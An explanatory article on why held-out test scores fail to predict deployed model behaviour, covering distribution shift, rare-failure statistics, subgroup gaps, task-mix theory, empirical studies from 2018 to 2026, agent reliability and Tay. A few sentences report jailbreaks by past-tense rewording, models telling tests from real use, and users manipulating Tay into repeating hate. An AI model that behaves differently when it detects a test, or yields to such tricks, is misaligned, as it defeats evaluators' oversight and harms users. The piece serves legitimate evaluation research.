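# Why AI developers are moving beyond test-set performance toward anticipating real-world model failures

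## What a test score tells a developer, and what it leaves out

Machine learning builds computer programs, called models, from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. The developer then needs to know whether the model can handle other inputs. For several decades, developers have usually judged this by a test score, the share of correct answers the model gives on examples that were not used in training.

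Developers still publish test scores, but many now also do work that can be called failure anticipation. Before or during a release, they identify likely failures, estimate their rates and prepare for them. A failure mode is one specific way in which a system can go wrong, such as inventing a legal precedent, and its failure rate is the share of uses in which it occurs. Much of this work concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise, translate and write. It also concerns agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to take actions such as editing files or calling services. In deployment, meaning use by real people or inside a real process, both receive inputs that no test author thought of.

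### Held-out testing and its assumption

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled photographs of skin lesions. A model trained on all of them could score perfectly by memorising them, and the score would not show how well it would do on the next patient. So the developer trains the model on 9,000 and uses the other 1,000, called the held-out test set, to estimate how often it is right. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring rule that many developers share so that they can compare models.

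Using a test score to predict how well a model will work for users assumes that each test example and each future input is drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning the same pool of possible inputs with the same frequencies. Random splitting makes this true of the 1,000 test photographs, because they come from the same pile as the other 9,000, but nothing guarantees it for the images that a clinic with a different camera will send next year. A difference between the distribution of test inputs and that of inputs in use is called a distribution shift.

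In the letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes two ways a deployed model can lose accuracy over time. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a speech recogniser trained mostly on American speakers gains many British users. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when inflation raises the price of a house that has not itself changed.

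Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that held-out testing is suited to comparing algorithms and data sources but does not guarantee how a model will behave in deployment. They cite a 1986 proposal to evaluate language systems on both a random sample of inputs and a set of rewordings with the same meaning. They say the success of statistical methods in the 1990s narrowed testing to a single held-out score.

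The assumption can also fail in a way that inflates the score. If benchmark questions end up in the training data, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Most developers neither track nor disclose this problem, called data contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts.

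### What a score does establish

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 held-out questions correctly. Its score is 95%, and the standard formula for a proportion gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. Another model that scores 90% on the same questions is almost certainly worse at questions of this kind. A model that scores 94.5% may well be just as good as the first, and the developer would need a larger test to tell them apart. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin.

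*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a statistical framework for interpreting such results published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy in the example is exactly 95%, with no uncertainty, and the interval of 93.6% to 96.4% applies only to its generalized accuracy. Even the broader population consists of questions like those in the benchmark, which may not resemble what users ask.

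Keller and colleagues also estimate how difficult each question is and break down the variance in the results. A plain average discards this information, which can matter a good deal. For example, a model that always gets the same 5% of questions wrong and a model that has a random 5% chance of getting any question wrong both score about 95%. Asking three times and taking the majority answer raises the second model's accuracy to about 99.3%, if its errors are independent, but doesn't change the first model's accuracy.

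Developers can use a held-out score to detect memorisation (if the test stayed out of training), rank models on a defined kind of question, and check whether a new version has become worse at it. That may be enough to choose between two training methods. Deciding whether to release a model is harder because it depends on what happens to people, and the same score can accompany very different outcomes for them.

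### Rare failures

A developer might test a medical chatbot for one dangerous failure, such as recommending a lethal dose, and find no case in 1,000 trials. The result is reassuring, but it can't rule out a low failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. So 1,000 trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot used 10 million times a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day.

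The figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But a failure mode that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000, and it would still produce 1,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure, and the product could still fail ten times a day. A person or another model would also have to check each trial for failure. Brute-force testing gets expensive well before it reaches the rates that matter for a mass-market product, so researchers have tried to extrapolate the rates of rare failures from smaller samples.

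### Averages and the people inside them

A model can score 95% overall and still be right only half the time for some users. This happens if, for example, those users make up 2% of the test set and the model is right 95.9% of the time for everyone else. In a test of 1,000 questions, the subgroup would contribute 20 questions and account for 10 of the model's 50 errors.

If a developer fixed the problem completely, the subgroup's score would rise from 50% to 95.9%, but the overall score would rise by only 0.9 points, which is less than the margin of error. The developer could not learn much from the subgroup's 20 questions alone either, because the interval around 50% would run from about 28% to 72%. Finding the problem requires a test with enough examples from that group, and someone has to think of the group before collecting them.

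Distribution shift can make this weakness worse. Ng describes a speech recogniser that performed well on average but poorly on British accents, because few British speakers were in the training or test set. With the numbers above, if British speakers grow from 2% to 30% of users, overall accuracy falls from 95% to about 82%, although the model has not changed. Ng extends the point beyond demographic groups to a shopping site whose recommendations serve large sellers well but small sellers badly.

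Gaps between groups can be much wider than in this invented case. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A test set with few questions about Ethiopia would barely show the difference.

### Errors of unequal weight

Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, but not how serious its errors are. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compare a self-driving car misclassifying a can on the street with one misclassifying a pedestrian or a traffic sign. Suppose two driving models each make 50 errors in 1,000 scenes, so both are 95% accurate. The first model's errors all involve litter. The second makes 45 errors about litter and misses five pedestrians. If a litter error counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed pedestrian as 1,000, the totals are 50 and 5,045. These weights are made up,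 but any defensible choice would also rank the second model as more harmful.

The harm an error causes also depends on context. Missing a stop sign is more dangerous when cyclists are crossing than when the junction is empty, but a scoring rule that compares the model's output with a label treats both errors the same. Some harms can't sensibly be given a number. Rostamzadeh and colleagues observe that labeling a person as an animal differs in kind from confusing a cat with a dog, because it injures the person's dignity.

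Some failures matter more to users than others. In Ng's example, people using a search engine forgive a mediocre result for "apple pie recipe", but they lose trust in the engine if they type "youtube" and the site doesn't appear. Ng accepts in theory that developers could give important examples more weight in the score, but he warns that this does not always work in practice. To weight such cases, a developer must first know which inputs users care about most, and nobody has a full list for a general-purpose chatbot.

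Weighting every question equally may also influence what developers work on. Koyejo (2026) treats benchmarking as a principal–agent game, a model from economics in which one party rewards another for measured results on several tasks. In that model, the welfare lost from a benchmark depends on how well its questions match what society values, how easily performance on them improves, and how much that performance varies. This seems to imply that developers will work on questions that are easy to improve on but of little use, since a point gained there raises the average as much as a point gained anywhere else.

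### Long tasks

Many benchmarks score one answer to one question. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes dozens of actions, and an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the task needs 20 steps, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Over 100 steps it is about 37%. To finish 95% of 20-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

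The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never notices and repairs a mistake. Both assumptions are doubtful, and they can be roughly checked against figures reported by Bengio and colleagues. In late 2025 the best systems completed 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person about 25 minutes, and 50% of tasks that take just over two hours. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of work, 80% success at 25 minutes would imply 50% at about 78 minutes. The actual length was greater, so the calculation was too pessimistic, perhaps because agents recover from some of their errors. These task lengths are out of date, since they had been doubling about every seven months. Because success declines with length, a score on short tasks overstates success on long ones, and a developer can learn by how much only by running the long ones.

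Researchers at Princeton University, who ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs with twelve reliability metrics, call accuracy necessary but insufficient.

### The mix of tasks

Each organisation that adopts a model has its own work for it, and a benchmark has one fixed selection. The difference is easy to write down. Divide all work into tasks, numbered i. Let ℓᵢ be the model's expected loss on task i (its error rate, or its error rate times the cost of an error). Let bᵢ be the task's share of the benchmark and uᵢ its share of the organisation's use. Then:

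Benchmark loss = Σ bᵢℓᵢ

Loss in use = Σ uᵢℓᵢ

Loss in use − benchmark loss = Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ)ℓᵢ

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences uᵢ − bᵢ add up to zero. If the model were equally good at every task, the last sum would be zero and the choice of benchmark would not matter. The sum is positive when the tasks that make up a larger share of the organisation's use than of the benchmark have, on balance, a higher loss than the other tasks. The following invented case has one model and two firms.

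| Task | Model's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of use, firm A | Share of use, firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising letters | 2% | one third | 20% | 60% |
| Drafting replies | 3% | one third | 20% | 30% |
| Calculating refunds | 10% | one third | 60% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | | 5% | 7% | 3.1% |

The economist Joshua Gans builds a theory on this observation in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. He starts from the fact that AI performance is uneven across tasks, or "jagged", and concludes that a system does worse in deployment than on the benchmark if, and only if, the organisation relies most on the tasks where the system is weakest. (In the notation above, "most" has to mean more than the benchmark does.) Gans stresses that the gap is predictable, not noise, and that an organisation can audit its own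 task mix before committing to a system and direct its spending on reliability accordingly. In the table, halving the error rate on refunds would lower firm A's overall error by 3 points and firm B's by half a point. The benchmark would show an improvement of 1.7 points, which is too low for firm A and too high for firm B.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an earlier version of the theory, gives reasons to expect the gap to disadvantage the user. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can answer correctly, and the planks sag between them, where the model has to interpolate. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a walker spends 20% of the crossing on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians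 call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would be wrong to trust the engineer's average.

The full model replaces the alternating spans with pylons at random positions along a line, with density λ. Error is zero at a pylon and largest halfway between two, and its average within a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. A benchmark that takes one item from each gap would therefore show an average error of 1/(6λ). If users' tasks fall evenly along the line, more of them land in the longer gaps, and the average error for users is 1/(3λ), twice the benchmark's. For other arrangements of pylons the ratio is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Doubling the number of pylons at the same degree of irregularity halves both averages but leaves the ratio at two, while perfectly even spacing would reduce it to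 one. Gans offers this as a reason why headline scores can improve while users keep meeting surprising failures.

It is unclear how far the factor of two applies to real products, because it comes from the assumptions rather than from measurement. Users ask many common questions, which training data probably cover best. Benchmarks often use deliberately hard problems, such as competition mathematics, and a model may do worse on those than on typical requests. Either effect could close the gap or reverse it, as happens for firm B. The working paper's conditional statement still holds, because it makes the direction of the gap depend on each organisation's own mix of tasks.

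For that reason, Gans calls on providers to report performance by task category, so that buyers can weight the categories themselves. Some buyers have written their own benchmarks. Fortune (2025) reported that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, built an internal benchmark around its own tasks, including prospecting, nurturing leads and summarising service cases.

### The evaluation gap

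Rostamzadeh and colleagues name five shortcomings of standard testing, not all of which could be fixed by further calculations on the same test set. Standard testing treats all examples as equal and all failures as equal. It overlooks corner cases, which are unusual inputs or combinations of conditions, because failures are reduced to a percentage before anyone looks for a pattern in them. Checks for fairness or robustness, where they exist, are done separately rather than as part of one development process. Developers also have no standard document for showing buyers which tests a model passed and which it failed.

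Their comparison is with software engineering, where testers who know what a component should do write individual cases for it, each with a condition for passing. They then test the components together, because errors can compound in ways that isolated tests would not reveal. The paper recommends that machine-learning developers also write test cases for the corner cases of their particular task, rank them by the severity of failure, and plan them from the start of a project. It argues by analogy and reports no experiment. The analogy is also limited, more so now than in 2021, because a tester can list what a payment form should do but not everything that people will ask of a general-purpose language model.

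Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They trace it to three limits of testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right option by a shortcut that would not help a user who asks a question without listing possible answers.

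Benchmark results also fail to predict behaviour in use. In one study in their review, researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Since 2018, researchers have measured many such differences between test and use.

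Finally, no set of tests made before release can cover every way a model might fail later. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that putting a request into the past tense could get around some of that training, which nobody had thought to test for. According to the report, it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. When they can, even a well-chosen test may not show how they will behave later.

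An organisation that has scores by category and a record of its own use can reweight the scores to correct for subgroups, severity and task mix. But reweighting can't reveal a failure mode that no test item touches, so developers have to look for those outside the test set. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three methods that NIST's ARIA evaluation programme combines to do this. Model testing checks whether a system performs as its maker advertises. Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, covers hostile and malicious use. Field testing has people use the system in realistic scenarios, and can reveal effects that "are not known ahead of time". None of these methods is settled practice yet. Even for automated benchmarks, the most familiar kind of test, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in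 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

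## Studies that compared test scores with results in use, 2018 to 2026

Most studies that compare test scores with later results have used stored data from a new source, such as another hospital, as a stand-in for deployment. They measure the effect of new inputs, but not what doctors or customers do with a model's answers.

The studies examine whether the level of a score and the ranking of models carry over from the test to a new setting. The level carries over if a model that scored 90% on the test is also right about 90% of the time in the new setting. The ranking carries over if the best model on the test is still the best there. A hospital needs the level to estimate how many patients a model will misdiagnose, but the ranking is enough if it only has to choose between two products.

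### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They held back 20% of patients at NIH and Mount Sinai for testing. For pneumonia detection, they used the Indiana images only as an outside test.

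They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Training images | Held-out test, same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

Both networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital. Their Indiana scores were also lower, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 was too large to be due to chance.

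The jointly trained network scored 0.931 only when the test mixed Mount Sinai and NIH patients. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, hardly better than the single-hospital networks at either place. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients in the mixed test using only their hospital's pneumonia rate, without the X-ray, gave a score of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

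To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out test. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the held-out score went up, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The held-out score rose because the network made better use of which hospital each patient came from, information that does not help it detect pneumonia in Indiana patients.

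Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no necessary connection to it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink, because doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. Held-out images from the same clinics have the same ink, so a model that relies on the ink can still score well on them. The ink would be missing if the model were used before a doctor examined the patient.

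The pneumonia study does not show how much of the drop came from the shortcut. People labelled the Indiana images by hand, while software extracted the labels for the other hospitals from written reports, and this difference may account for part of the drop. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess how else the hospitals differed.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how image classifiers perform on new images collected in nearly the same way as the original test set. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s it was the best-known benchmark in computer vision. The researchers built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar range of upload dates and the same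 instructions to the people who checked the labels. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes.

Recht and colleagues then ran a decade's worth of models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Under a looser measure, which counts a model as correct if the right label is among its top five predictions, the best model lost 6 points, which the researchers equate with about five years of progress.

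Chance could not explain the drop, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent ten years keeping whatever scored well on the same test images, so that the scores reflected those images and not a general ability. In that case the newest models should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than older ones. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

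New accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scores 80% on the old test gets 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 78% gets 66.4%. Both lose more than 11 points, but the better model's lead grows from 2 points to 2.2. The ranking of models stayed almost the same on the new test, even though their scores fell.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to how the new set was matched to the old one. The matching relied on human judgements of how well each image fitted its label. After they remeasured these judgements and corrected for a statistical bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of an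 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction makes the models look less fragile than they did in 2019. It also makes test scores look less reliable, because a careful team trying to copy a benchmark unintentionally changed every score by several points. A company that builds its own test set would not notice such a shift, because it has no original to compare its test set with.

### Equal scores, different models

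Whereas Recht and colleagues compared models with different designs, D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared nearly identical ones. They studied underspecification, in which a training process can produce many models with equally good held-out scores, so the scores give no basis for choosing among them. If those models behave differently on other data, which one the developer gets is more or less a matter of chance.

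The simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately.

Suppose two forecasters fit an epidemic model to the same early data. One estimates a transmission rate β of 0.3 a day and an infectious period D of 10 days, and the other estimates β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both fit the data equally well because both give a growth rate, β − 1/D, of 0.2 a day. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, so the first forecaster predicts a peak of 30% (R = 3) and the second predicts one under 5% (R = 1.4). In simulations of this kind, D'Amour and colleagues found that the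 starting value given to the fitting program determined which forecast it produced.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers or more, which leaves far more room for this. The team trained a standard image model, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

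Heavy pixelation is an extreme test, and few people would deploy a model that is right a fifth of the time. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the spread between copies was only about twice as large as on comparable ordinary images. For a bigger and more accurate model, the spread was about five times as large as on ordinary images, so increasing scale had not removed the problem.

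Two of the other experiments were closer to real products. One used a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Its makers hoped to help clinics with few doctors, where cameras vary. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of the model and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies differed more from one another on these images than on the standard test. Two copies gave almost identical risk estimates for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. The experiment was small, with ten copies and 287 images from the new camera.

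The other experiment used 100 versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, trained to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the standard test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender leanings and the actual share of women in each job was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others. Some versions had learned to link professions with gender much more strongly than others, and this difference did not show in their standard test scores.

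Underspecification therefore differs from the problem with the ink. If the training data reward a shortcut, every model trained on them should learn it, and a developer can fix the data. When several solutions fit the data equally well, retraining with a new seed can produce a model with the same score but different faults. A developer who has checked one version can't assume that the next will behave the same way, even if the training procedure is unchanged.

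D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check for a behaviour the application needs. A developer can score subgroups separately, measure accuracy on data that differ in a known way, or alter a single input in a way that should not affect the answer and see whether it does.

### Rankings that carry over

The best evidence for test scores came from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to the large neural networks of the day. They measured each model's accuracy on a held-out test and on data from a different source, then plotted one against the other, stretching the scale near 0% and 100% to make differences there visible.

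In most cases, plotting models' scores on new data against their ordinary test scores gave points very close to a line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, the old score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new one. The figure was 98.4% for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years and scored on the region where each did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. For these tasks, a developer who raised the ordinary test score could expect to do better on new data too.

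This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' findings because the two studies compared models with very different gaps in accuracy. The lines were fitted to models whose accuracies are often tens of points apart, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were within a few tenths of a point of each other. A line can fit the whole range almost perfectly and still not help in choosing between two models with nearly equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues found the same with 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, all about equally accurate for British volunteers in a medical database. The predictors' ranking on the British test had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people of other backgrounds. A ten-point lead on a benchmark is therefore much better evidence that a model will do better in use than a half-point lead, even when the test is large enough to make the half-point statistically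 significant.

Miller and colleagues also found tasks where accuracy on the ordinary test did not closely track accuracy on new data. The clearest example was detecting breast cancer in tissue slides, where the new data came from a hospital that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to make models less sensitive to such differences, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

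Later work showed that models that do better on a familiar distribution can even do worse on a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines what happens when some training labels are wrong and the data contain nuisance features, meaning details with no bearing on the answer. Under these conditions, memorising the wrong labels can produce this pattern, and making the model larger can strengthen it. Large data sets usually contain some wrong labels, so these conditions are not unusual.

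### Patients for whom the ranking reverses

A ranking that holds on average may still be wrong for many of the people included in that average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in seven comparisons, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, wildlife photographs and online comments.

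For the X-rays, the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all these images, the correlation between a model's accuracy on test images from the original collections and its accuracy on the new ones was 0.86, much as Miller and colleagues would have predicted. But in a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher test scores tended to do worse.

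Both figures can be true because a model that does slightly worse on most images can still have the higher average if it does much better on the rest. Suppose model A scores higher than model B on the home test. On 77% of the new patients, A is right 65% of the time and B 70%. On the other 23%, A is right 95% of the time and B 60%. Overall, A is right 72% of the time and B 68%, although B would be the better choice for 77% of the patients.

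The team found the subset with a search program they named OODSelect. They recorded which images each model got right, fixed the number of images to select, and had the program look for a selection on which models with higher home accuracy scored lower. Because such a search might find a reversal in pure noise, they measured the final correlation on models that had played no part in the search. The reversal remained even when those models had a different kind of architecture, though its strength changed. Random selections of images kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, which suggests that the subset was not simply a collection of hard or mislabelled cases.

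It is less clear what distinguishes the patients in the subset. Models that improved overall got worse for patients with an enlarged central chest area and for those with disorders of the lining of the lungs. But one category of lung-lining disorder accounted for 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole collection, a difference too small to help a hospital decide which patients it should not use the model on. The tissue slides and most of the photographs came with no information of this kind.

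*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis's account for MIT, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range matches a column in the paper that gives, for each data set, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The 6% comes from a benchmark of drawings and photographs and the 75% from the X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 is weak and accounts for 9% of the variation between models, and it doesn't mean that the top model came last. The X-ray result is much stronger than that threshold, but "worse than many others" would be a safer reading than "the worst".

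In the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the overall positive correlation "can be" an artefact of lumping different examples together. An earlier version of the paper used "often" instead.

The reversal did not appear in newer vision-language models, which learn from images together with text and had no special training for these tasks. Their correlation on the selected images was positive in every data set, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that such models avoid shortcuts. The models may have seen both sets of images during training, since many are public, or neither, and in either case comparing results on the two sets is not very informative. The study's language-only models ranged from BERT to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the results don't establish how often rankings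 reverse for current chatbots.

A hospital is unlikely to repeat the search, which used up to 4,200 trained models per data set and needs correct labels for the new images. More simply, it can compare the candidate models on a few hundred labelled cases of its own, both overall and for the patient groups it has reason to worry about, before trusting a published ranking.

### The "37% gap" for agents

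*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of evidence from software engineering and medicine, reports that companies buying AI agents commit substantial resources before evidence from deployment exists. One figure seems to be used in place of that evidence. A 2026 article by the AI Accelerator Institute, for example, says that research from late 2025 found a 37% gap between laboratory benchmark scores and real-world performance for business agents.

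*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes that companies judge AI agents on cost, speed, security and reliability as well as accuracy. It mentions in passing a 37% gap between test scores and results in use, which Mehta did not measure. For that figure, it cites *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), a technical report from Amazon's cloud-computing division.

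In another report that is not about deployment, Shu and colleagues tested whether a team of agents, with a supervisor assigning work to specialists, does better than one agent with all the tools. They wrote 30 scenarios each for travel planning, mortgages and software development. One language model played the user, another invented the results of the agents' actions, and a third judged whether each conversation had met a list of conditions.

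| Scenarios | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The 37 is the difference in the last row, which the report describes as a regression of "up to 37%" for the single agent. Both figures in that row come from laboratory tests of two different designs, without customers, so the difference doesn't show how an agent's performance changes between the laboratory and real use. It is also only a rough comparison of the designs, because with 30 scenarios the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points in each direction. To measure the gap that the articles describe, someone would have to record the same agent's success rate on a benchmark and with real customers, and score both in the same way.

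Mehta reports that agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, succeeded at 60% of tasks in a single run but at only 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. The figures come from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. The AI Accelerator Institute's article also changes the meaning of these figures, describing them as a fall from 60% to 25% "under production load conditions".

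The agents succeeded in 60% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success on each attempt, they would have completed only about 2% (0.6⁸) of tasks eight times in a row. The agents therefore did some tasks reliably and failed repeatedly at others. A company could run each task several times to find the reliable ones, and use the agent only for those.

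Mehta's own experiment also used only unreleased agents. He ran six agents on 300 business tasks and asked 15 people who lead AI projects at companies to rate how ready the agents were for release. A score combining his five measures had a correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. Mehta describes this as predicting "production success", but the ratings are expert opinions, not results in use. They do suggest that people who deploy agents already give accuracy less weight than it gets in benchmark tables. The experts cared most about reliability, and one preferred a predictable agent that works 70% of the time to an erratic one that works 80% of the time.

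## How developers learned to look for failures before release, 2016 to 2023

Before most of these studies appeared, some companies had already released systems that failed in public in ways their tests had missed. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

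In Microsoft's apology for its chatbot Tay, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the research executive Peter Lee wrote that the company had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay under many conditions before release. But that work was meant to make conversations with Tay pleasant, and Microsoft had overlooked the kind of coordinated attack that some users began on the first day. Part of the attack took no skill because, as the technology site Neowin reported, users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, some of which was hateful.

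Users caused this distribution shift on purpose by choosing inputs to make the model fail. More testing with cooperative users would probably not have exposed the problem. A tester asked to make the model embarrass Microsoft might have tried the repeat command within an hour.

### Face analysis and the faces in the benchmark

Two years later, in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale. They counted errors separately for four groups, defined by gender and skin type.

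| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 35% on a two-way choice is very poor, since guessing would be wrong half the time. Image quality does not seem to explain the result. Microsoft's program made errors only on darker-skinned women in the South African photographs, which were consistent in resolution and pose and included people of all skin types.

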